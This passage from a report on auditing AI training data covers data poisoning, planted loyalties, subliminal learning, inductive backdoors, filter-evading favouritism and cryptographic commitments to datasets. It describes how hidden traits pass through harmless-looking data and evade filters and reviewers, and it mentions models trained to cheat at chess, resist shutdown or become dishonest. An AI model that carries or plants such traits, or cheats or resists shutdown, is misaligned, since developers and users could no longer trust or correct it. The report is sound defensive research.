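Search tools can find such repetition almost instantly if the auditor knows the phrase. The best known, infini-gram, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, as are all copies of a phrase in a corpus. Because the list is sorted, a search can find them by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 44 steps for 15 trillion tokens.

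The index is large but practical. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) reports that it takes five bytes per token, plus two for the text itself, which comes to 105 terabytes for the example corpus. Infini-gram took about two days to index 1.4 trillion tokens on one server. Khan and Pandey's method, which uses a graphics processor, indexed 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes. At that rate, a single server could index the example corpus in pieces in about 39 hours.

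*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and made 46 terabytes searchable, including three months of Common Crawl. The system counts a short phrase in under half a second. The researchers used it to look for questions from published AI tests and found up to 40% of one test, SQuAD, in web crawls. They could do this because they already had the questions, just as Waight and colleagues could trace Chinese state media because they had collected the original articles.

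An auditor can also search the dataset for text the model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds long word-for-word matches between an open OLMo model's answer and its complete training data, taking about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The tool can help only after the model has produced something suspicious, which a backdoored model may do only when its input contains the trigger. If the output is random gibberish, it probably won't match anything.

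Exact search also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often could no longer find the source of a longer piece of code after someone renamed its variables, because every new name interrupts the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also accepts similar words and small insertions or deletions, so "bronze medals" is a partial match for "gold medal". It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. Such a search would help an auditor find variations on a planted claim, but not guess an unknown trigger.

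An auditor could instead search the index for every unusual string that appears in a few hundred documents. Ordinary web text contains a vast number of these, including product codes, usernames and footers copied across a site, so the search would return another long list of false alarms.

Knowing the principal would help much more. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain politician, and all 250 poisoned documents do. Searching for the name would leave 1.5 million documents, which Gemini 4 Argon could read for about $6,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would then have to check about 1,500 wrongly flagged documents along with the poisoned ones. An auditor without a suspect could repeat this for each likely principal, such as the company's own executives and major governments.

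Banerjee and Aarne discuss a similar problem, finding the data behind a known bad behaviour. They consider it unsolved but easier than general filtering, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. The method fails if the poisoned data never names its principal.

### A test on loyalty-inducing data

Lamerton and Roger tested whether a model could spot loyalty-inducing data without knowing the principal. They used data from their experiment in which about 60,000 conversations trained models to encourage extreme acts, including violence, by users who supported a particular politician. They mixed this data with ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They then drew 100 transcripts at random from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data. The instructions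 didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger point out that even one flagged transcript would be enough to start an investigation. That is encouraging, because questioning the trained models revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the principal. But the samples were tiny, and the last row depends on a single transcript. The monitor also missed many poisoned transcripts. A sample of 100 from the first mix should contain about 12, and the monitor gave the top rating to five. Some of those it missed may have been refusals, which the researchers included to keep the loyalty narrow and which would look harmless to any reader.

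In each mix, the monitor also gave its top rating to two clean transcripts, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 million documents in the example corpus. Web pages differ from chats, so the actual number could be much higher or lower.

The poison was also far more concentrated than it would be in a pretraining dataset. Even the lowest share, 3.125%, is nearly two million times the share in the example corpus, which has 250 poisoned documents in 15 billion. A random sample of 100 conversations at 3.125% has a 96% chance of containing poison, while a random sample of 100 documents from the example corpus has a chance of about one in 600,000. The poisoned conversations were also unusually blatant, because they showed a chatbot urging political violence. A monitor might give a low rating to a conversation that merely favoured one company's products.

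### Why smaller files are easier to audit

These results are more relevant to post-training, where the files are much smaller. The table repeats the earlier calculations for the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples listed in *Alignment Pretraining*. It includes a case with 1,000 poisoned examples, roughly the number at which Pallakonda and colleagues' password-stealing backdoor often began to work.

| Where the auditor looks | Poisoned share | Random sample for a 95% chance of finding one | False alarms at a rate of 0.1% |
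|---|---|---|---|
| Example corpus, 250 poisoned | 1 in 60 million | 180 million | 15 million |
| Fine-tuning file, 250 poisoned | 1 in 8,400 | 25,000 | 2,100 |
| Fine-tuning file, 1,000 poisoned | 1 in 2,100 | 6,300 | 2,100 |

At five minutes each, one person could review 2,100 false alarms in a little over four working weeks. If the dataset contained 1,000 poisoned examples and the classifier caught them all, about a third of its flags would be correct. Even at the 2% rate from Lamerton and Roger's test, the classifier would raise 42,000 false alarms, which a stronger model could reread cheaply. People could read the smallest categories in full, such as the 69 "hardcoded" examples.

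Post-training is also a likely place to plant a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web data can create a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes to the model than an outsider can make. They add that simple backdoors planted in post-training are somewhat easier to detect, because the trigger appears in the data as plain text. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the post-training files, although checking only those would miss a backdoor planted in the pretraining data.

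An auditor may miss the poison even in a small dataset. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, a total that one person could read in a couple of weeks. The poison made the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed to the dataset. Many of the poisoned examples were simply a request for a question on a topic, such as matrices, followed by a suitable question.

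Furukawa and Oprea tried several automatic filters and scored them by F1, which combines precision with recall, here the share of the poison that a filter finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter scored 0.378, where a perfect one would score 1. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have found 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 62 clean ones. A human reader might not have done better, since a request for a mathematics question is normal in a file of mathematics exercises.

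## Can data that looks harmless implant a loyalty?

The poisoned questions in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment looked ordinary, but they were examples of what the attacker wanted the model to produce. Other researchers have changed a model's preferences with text that had no visible connection to those preferences, such as lists of numbers. An auditor could read every line of such a file and still not know how it would change a model.

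So far, these methods have produced favouritism, personas and triggered behaviours. None of the experiments below produced a broad secret loyalty.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, named it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure in four steps:

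1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the animal its teacher was told to love, although its training data never mentioned an animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

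More complicated behaviours can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on number lists generated by the teacher, with no names or French, partly acquired this backdoor.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student afterwards |
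|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cats | 100,000 number lists | 8% name a cat (original model) | 42% |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | 0.0% in French (prompts with a man's name) | 23.5% |
| Cheats at computer chess | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% of games (original model) | 58.3% |
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to everyday requests | 27.3% correct (original model) | 44.1% or 59.8%, depending on the training method |

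In the French and chess experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained the students on both the text and the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position. When they used only the written numbers, implanting the French backdoor took 4.5 million lists, and the student's rate peaked at 17.0%. Developers do train models on another model's probabilities, and an auditor who received only the text would then be missing part of the training data.

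### Why the two models need the same starting point

The effect mostly vanishes when teacher and student come from different starting models. For example, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A student built on another model, Nemotron, scored 9.8% before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% after. It could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly.

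Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains as a claim about the student's first training step. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change d to those weights gave the teacher its trait. For any prompt, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If training reduces the square of that difference, the student's first step is

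s = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η · ‖J · d‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student towards that change if the trait affects the outputs at all. This holds whatever the prompts are about. They can ask for lists of numbers, for example, provided that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it writes.

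If the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the difference in their outputs comes from general differences between the two models. Training the student to reduce that difference doesn't necessarily give it the teacher's trait.

The argument's guarantee covers only one small training step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the student's later steps need not stay aligned with the trait. Cloud and colleagues did show the effect over full training in a small image classifier, an experiment described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The teacher network had extra outputs that nobody trained directly, but training it to recognise handwritten digits changed them as a side effect. A student trained to copy only these extra outputs, on synthetic images such as random noise, learned to recognise digits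 too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanism in language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector while the teacher was writing its number lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They propose that the vector changes both what the model writes about cats and, through quirks of that model, which numbers it picks. Another model has different quirks, so training it on the same numbers doesn't give it the preference.

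The numbers might instead carry a meaning that a reader could learn to recognize. For example, a model that favors cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of the model they used as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful association, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that meaningless quirks carry much of the signal. If they are right, even a careful human reader couldn't find that part of it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that automatic screening before training also missed the signals the paper studied or detected them only weakly, although auditors could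 recover some of them from the trained model.

### Harmless facts that add up

A reader can understand every document in a file and still fail to predict what a model will learn from the whole file. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one experiment, summarised in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were in the 19th century. In another, a model trained on facts about Adolf Hitler adopted his persona. A fact-checker could approve every entry in that file, because the persona comes from the combination of facts.

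*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case. Researchers trained a model only to match numbers with cities, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. The model then brought up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi history unprompted. One explanation for such results is that the model infers what kind of writer would produce all of the training data, then writes like that person.

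Betley and colleagues also created "inductive backdoors", in which the model works out a conditional behaviour and applies it to cases outside its training examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary backdoors seemed to share an internal switch between modes of behaviour, while inductive ones looked more like a bias attached to particular concepts. A detector built to find the shared switch would therefore miss inductive backdoors.

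*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to a loyalty. None of the dataset filters tested reliably removed covert favouritism towards a chosen person, country or religion. The strength of the favouritism depended on the share of the training data that carried it, not on the number of examples. Filters did much better on data with a readable theme. A model told exactly what to look for flagged every example in two of the datasets from Betley and colleagues.

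Developers can also cause such effects by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a case at Anthropic in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. This came to light only after release, even though the company had all the data and good reason to avoid the result.

Draganov and colleagues thought their examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. Ye and colleagues have since run such a test on other data. They assembled 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets whose unexpected side effects covered eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers examined 64 datasets that ranged from predictable to surprising. The researchers correctly predicted a behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading AI model.

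Human reviewers therefore seem to do only slightly better than guessing on this kind of data. AI reviewers look more promising, although larger models were not reliably better. A real audit would probably be harder for both, because reviewers who can score 50% by guessing must be choosing from a short list of answers, which an auditor doesn't have.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of the subliminal-learning experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. A developer that trains all the weights may therefore be at much less risk.

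The effect can also depend on small details of the conversation. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, training raised a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the trained model's rate was only 12.9%. The researchers call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of the training method.

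That may be too dismissive, because they also note that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) changed how the student model was trained and produced the effect in models that had seemed immune. A failed attempt to produce the effect with one training method therefore doesn't show that the dataset is safe with another.

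The effect can also occur when a student is trained on a judge's scores instead of a teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded it according to the scores of a judge model that preferred one animal. The student received none of the judge's text, but its preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 settings that they could evaluate. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%, and often had no measurable effect on the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. None of these experiments covered pretraining.

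Students may also pick up a topic from the teacher without picking up its attitude toward that topic. When Amjith and colleagues instructed the teacher to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. This matters for loyalties because a model that mentions a politician more often isn't necessarily serving that politician. Dubiński and colleagues give secret loyalties as one reason for their work, but they studied simpler behaviours because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure.

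The students in the number experiments usually trained on nothing but the teacher's output. *Alignment Pretraining* lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, of which 100,000 number lists would make up less than 5%. If planting covert favouritism depends on the share of the data that carries it, an attacker might need a great many examples. A tenth of that file would be 210,000 examples, compared with the few hundred that can plant a simple backdoor. An auditor might not recognise any of them as harmful but could still ask where so large a batch came from.

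### What records of synthetic data could show

The number lists in the cat experiment look random, but the instruction that produced them is in plain English. Keeping a record of the instruction with each synthetic example could therefore reveal what the example does not. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. For synthetic data, a useful record would include the prompts, which the EU summary can leave out even though it names the models that wrote the data.

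| Entry in the record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Whether the writer and the student share a starting model | A trait that the writer picked up in its own training |
| Full instructions, including the system prompt | An order to favour someone | A teacher whose trait comes from fine-tuning |
| Rules for keeping or discarding examples | A biased selection | A biased scoring model behind a neutral rule |
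| Who requested and approved the batch | A file that nobody approved, or a person to question | An approver who is careless or part of the plot |

The model's version matters because developers often train new models on the output of related ones, as Google did within its Gemini 3 family. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these models share starting weights, but the company could record whether they do. Different starting weights would make ordinary subliminal learning unlikely, but they wouldn't rule out every kind of covert data, since the favouritism that Draganov and colleagues studied also passed between model families.

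If the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning, its instructions may look as harmless as its output. An auditor would then need records of the teacher's own training data, and perhaps of the training data for any model that generated that data. A single missing record could prevent the auditor from tracing the trait to its source.

Disclosure is less likely to reveal a trait that comes from how examples were selected. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also used a dataset made up entirely of genuine preference data, in which the choice of examples carried the hidden trait. Accurate records of where each example came from would not reveal that trait. The developer would also have to record how it chose the examples and keep the ones it rejected, so that an auditor could compare the two groups. For reinforcement learning, Kim and Choi's result suggests that developers should also record the judge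 model and its instructions.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. At 1,000 bytes per example, records for 2.1 million fine-tuning examples would take up 2.1 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Confidential inspection would protect any trade secrets in the instructions.

An insider who plants data can also write a false record, so an auditor would want some way to check the instructions. Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that, in theory, the data itself can identify them. Suppose a model wrote a dataset under the instruction s*. An auditor runs the same model with some other instruction s and measures its average loss on the data:

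L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

Here H doesn't depend on s, and D measures how much the model's answers under s differ from its answers under s*. D is zero when the two instructions match and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. The true instruction therefore gives the lowest loss.

The researchers could not try every possible instruction, so they built a method that searches for one with a low loss. Given only the starting model and the number lists, it recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Most of the other methods they tried never did. The search also worked when they mixed the lists with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector instead of a written instruction, and animal preferences are much simpler than loyalties.

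The same calculation might help an auditor check a developer's record of the instruction used to generate the data. In these experiments, the average loss was 0.410 under the true instruction and 0.516 under the model's default one. If a developer falsely recorded that the model had used its default instruction, an auditor could see that another instruction fitted the data better. The auditor would need access to the exact model that generated the data, which companies rarely give outsiders.

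A record that the developer locked when the model wrote the data is also better evidence than one an employee could have edited after the investigation began.

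## How can a developer commit to a dataset without publishing it?

A developer can publish a commitment, a short value computed from its training data, without revealing the data. If the developer later gives a court an altered version of the data, the court can tell because that version doesn't produce the published value.

### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. The most important property here is collision resistance, which *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) defines informally as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same output. With such a pair, a dishonest developer could train on one document and show an auditor the other.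 Finding a collision in SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts.

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) therefore adds a random number, called a nonce, to each document before hashing it. The developer keeps the nonce secret until it needs to reveal the document.

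A developer could hash the whole dataset as one file, but would have to hand over all of it to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the documents separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, remains.

### A Merkle tree with four documents

The arithmetic is possible by hand with a toy function in place of SHA-256. Suppose documents A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 47, 85 and 30, and the rule for combining two hashes is

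join(x, y) = the remainder when 3x + 5y is divided by 97

The developer builds the tree in three steps:

1. Join A and B: 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271, which leaves 77.
2. Join C and D: 3 × 85 + 5 × 30 = 405, which leaves 17.
3. Join the two results: 3 × 77 + 5 × 17 = 316, which leaves 25.

The developer publishes only the root, 25. To prove later that C is in the dataset, it gives the checker C and an inclusion proof of two numbers, 30 (the hash of D) and 77 (the result for A and B). The checker hashes C to get 85, joins 85 with 30 to get 17, and joins 77 with 17 to get 25. This matches the published root, and the checker has not seen the text of A, B or D. If the developer had altered C so that its hash was 86, the same steps would give 20 and then 40, and the proof would fail.

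The toy function is easy to cheat because many pairs of numbers leave the same remainder, so a real tree uses a secure hash throughout. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, also labels document hashes differently from joined hashes, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a document.

### Proofs for 15 billion documents

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold, so an inclusion proof, which shows that one document among n is in the dataset, needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For the example corpus of 15 billion documents, log₂ n is about 33.8, so the proof needs 34 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 1,088 bytes, and the root is still only 32 bytes.

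Building the tree takes few computing resources compared with AI training. At four bytes of text per token, the example corpus is about 60 terabytes, and a processor hashing one gigabyte per second would finish in about 17 hours. The document hashes would take up 480 gigabytes.

### Proving that a document is absent

For an exclusion proof, the developer sorts the documents by hash. In the toy example, the order is 12, 30, 47, 85. Suppose an auditor asks about a document whose hash is 60. The developer gives inclusion proofs for 47 in third position and 85 in fourth. Because these positions are adjacent, a sorted tree cannot contain 60. In the example corpus, the two proofs would total about 2.2 kilobytes.

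The argument fails if the tree isn't sorted, because a dishonest developer could have put 60 in first position. An auditor can rule this out without access to any of the text by going through the 480 gigabytes of document hashes once, checking their order and recomputing the root.

Nonces also prevent an auditor from working out where a document belongs, because its hash then depends on a secret number. The developer could instead use a verifiable random function, which gives each document a single value that only the developer can compute, along with a proof that the value is correct.

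### Why exact matching fails

An exclusion proof covers only one exact sequence of characters. Developers strip menus and adverts from web pages, cut up long documents and convert the text to tokens, so the hash of a page rarely matches the hash of the training data made from it. A developer could give a valid exclusion proof for a poisoned page after training on nearly all of its text.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, deal with cutting by hashing every short window of tokens as well as each whole batch. If t₁, t₂, … are the token numbers and L is the window length, the hash of the window starting at position r is

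h(r) = t_r · a^(L−1) + t_(r+1) · a^(L−2) + … + t_(r+L−1), modulo p

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Moving the window along by one token takes only a few operations, because the program subtracts the token that leaves and adds the one that enters. A checker can then find a fragment wherever the developer cut the document, as long as both use the same method of dividing text into tokens.

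Liu and Sharma's example code uses windows of 32 tokens, so a document of 1,000 tokens has 969 windows. Changing one token affects at most 32 windows, and the others still match. But if every 32nd token is changed, 31 in all, no window matches. A paraphrase or translation would usually have the same effect.

Windows also need more space, since the example corpus has almost one per token. Liu and Sharma's website compresses the hashes into a Bloom filter, a structure that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. With a false-match rate of 1%, the filter for the example corpus would take up just under 20 terabytes. If the developer published the filter, competitors could test it for passages from sources they suspected the developer had used, and attackers could check whether their planted text had got in. Giving the filter only to an auditor would be safer.

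For audio, *MerkleSpeech* (2026) replaces file hashes with perceptual fingerprints, which depend on how a recording sounds rather than on its exact bytes. Similar fingerprints exist for text, but an approximate match is weaker evidence than an exact one, and the lack of a match still doesn't rule out a thorough rewrite.

### What the developer should commit to

To be useful against poisoning, a commitment has to cover every training stage, not only pretraining, and the decisions that shaped the data.

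| Material | What to include | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Text before and after cleaning, web address, collection date | Whether a page now known to be poisoned was in the declared data |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Every example, even in the smallest files, and who approved it | Whether anyone changed a file after approval |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, judge models and their instructions | Whether the recorded instructions favoured someone |
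| Synthetic data | Model version, full instructions, rejected examples | Whether the instructions or the selection were biased |
| Filters | Code, settings and the documents removed | Whether someone weakened a filter |
| Order and repetition | Position of each example and number of repeats | Whether some examples had extra weight |

Several recent designs cover parts of this list. *OVIG* (2026) includes each example's position in its hash, so swapping two examples changes the root. It also fixes the batch size, the preprocessing and other training rules in advance. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each hash covers the example's source, its licence and a record of how the developer processed it. The developer can also prove that it chose examples within set quotas, such as a limit for each language, without revealing which ones.

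A tree sorted by hash does not record the training order, so a developer that wants to offer exclusion proofs needs a second tree over the same data.

### When to commit, and who keeps what

The developer should publish the root for each stage before training on that stage's data. If it waits until someone raises suspicions, it can remove the poisoned data from its records first and commit to the cleaned version.

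Committing early can also block some attacks. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a system for labelled sound recordings in which the training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match the original, as it would if even one label had changed. In a language model's pipeline, the same check would catch a junior employee who added a file to the training folder after the developer had computed the root. It wouldn't catch someone who added the file earlier or who controlled the checking program.

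Some data doesn't exist before training starts, such as the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma record each batch as the model trains on it, and each record contains the hash of the one before, so altering an early record would break the chain. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that developers sign a finished model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication.

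The developer should record the root somewhere they can't quietly replace it. One option is a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, an open-source tool, describes this arrangement for model signatures, which the tool can record in a log run by the Sigstore project. With nonces, a 32-byte root reveals nothing about a developer's sources, so trade secrecy is a weak objection to publishing it. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 calls for a root.

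The developer also has to keep the data and the nonces, because nobody can check the root without them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, copies in several places, regular re-hashing, and a rule that more than one person must approve any change. They warn that many such measures slow a company's staff, which discourages adoption. An outside custodian would be more independent. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would collect training data and license it to developers. The trust was meant to share the profits of AI, but one like it could also compute the root itself.

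Privacy and copyright law may require a developer to delete some documents. Common Crawl explains that it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it responds to removal requests by filtering later crawls and hiding the pages from its search tools. With a Merkle tree, a developer can delete a document and keep its hash, and the proofs for all other documents will still work. An insider could abuse this to destroy poisoned examples, so the developer needs to log a reason and an approval for each deletion.

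### Opening the commitment to a court or auditor

The developer opens part of the commitment by handing over the requested documents, their nonces and their inclusion proofs. The court recomputes the root and compares it with the logged root. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes the same kind of selective opening for arms control, where a state would commit to a declaration and later reveal chosen parts to an inspector.

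An auditor can also choose positions in the tree at random, which stops the developer from hand-picking a harmless sample. If the developer has lost or is withholding 1% of the documents, a request for 300 random positions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). A sample of that size is a good test of whether the developer still has its data, but it would almost never include one of 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion.

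If the data is too sensitive to reveal, the developer may be able to answer questions about it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that does this. The developer first commits to its data and model weights. An auditor can then ask for a calculation on the committed data and receive the result with a proof that the developer carried it out correctly.

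### What a commitment proves

Once the root is in the log, a checker can detect any change the developer makes to the record. An auditor can also ask whether a known bad document is in the committed data and get an answer that the developer can't fake. If researchers found 250 poisoned web pages, for example, they could ask every developer with a commitment for an inclusion or exclusion proof for each page. This would be far more precise than checking whether published summaries mention Common Crawl.

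The commitment does not show that the list is complete. If an insider trained the model on 250 extra documents and left them out of the tree, every inclusion proof would still verify. The developer could even give a valid exclusion proof for each poisoned document, even though the model was trained on it.

A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the committed data. The root binds the trainer only to the dataset the trainer hashed, although *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* says at one point that it binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used". Elsewhere, the paper says more carefully that its method establishes the integrity of records, not the correctness of the training. To connect the data to the weights, the developer needs a proof of training data.

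Nor does the commitment show that the contents are harmless, since a poisoned document has a hash like any other.

### Systems in use and their costs

Most current signing systems cover finished models, not training data. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash of each. Developers could sign datasets in the same way, the coalition notes, but a signature shows only who made a claim, not whether the claim is true.

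In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) named dataset signatures as the next step for the open-source project behind this standard. A talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) described a single manifest for models and datasets, which could help users find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

The largest planned commitment to training data comes from Common Crawl (2025), which announced that it would work with a company called Constellation Network to publish hashes of its web crawls on a blockchain, so that anyone could check a copy. It expected to have this ready later in 2025. In The Defiant's *Constellation Network and Common Crawl Provide Secure Validation of AI Training Data*, Constellation's chief technology officer presents the project as an answer to doubts about whether datasets can be trusted. The hashes can only show that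 a copy matches the original crawl, which may itself contain poisoned pages.

Whether such hashes cover whole files or single pages affects how much data a developer must hand over to prove that a page is in the dataset. The July 2026 crawl has 2.14 billion pages in 100,000 main archive files, according to Common Crawl (2026). If each hash covers one file, proving that a single page is in the crawl means handing over a file of about 21,000 pages, or about 0.9 gigabytes. With one hash per page, the proof would need the page itself and 31 hashes totaling 992 bytes.

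Two research teams have measured how much overhead record-keeping adds to training. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) hashed the datasets and each processing step, and stored the hashes in a transparency log. In preliminary tests fine-tuning small models, this added less than 8% overhead to training. Liu and Sharma measured up to 19% more time and 11% more memory when training a model with 2 billion parameters. Their figures include fingerprinting the weights at every step and repeating 1% of the steps as a check, so committing to the data alone should add less overhead. Neither team tested its system on a training run close to the size of the example corpus.

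## How can anyone check that the committed data produced the model?

A commitment fixes a list of documents. The developer still has to show that training on those documents, and nothing else, produced the finished weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a protocol for checking this a proof of training data. The developer gives an auditor a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The transcript must be faithful, meaning that each checkpoint results from training on the stated data. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer can't find another dataset that would produce the same final weights if the model were actually trained on it. Without uniqueness, a developer could train on poisoned data and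 then look for a clean dataset that explains the model equally well.

### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. This approach goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for proving who trained a model. For training data, it would work like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and commits to them.
2. The auditor picks some segments of the run at random.
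3. For each segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start and trains on the data that the developer declared for it.
4. The auditor compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

If the developer also trained on other data in that segment, the two sets of weights should differ. Re-running the entire training would be the most thorough check, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined.

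Suppose instead that the auditor replays each training step with probability q, and that undeclared data affected k steps. The chance of replaying at least one affected step is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If the auditor replays a random 1% of training steps and undeclared data affected 250 steps, the chance of replaying at least one affected step is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the data affected only five steps, the chance is about 5%.

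| Steps with undeclared data | Auditor replays 0.1% of steps | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

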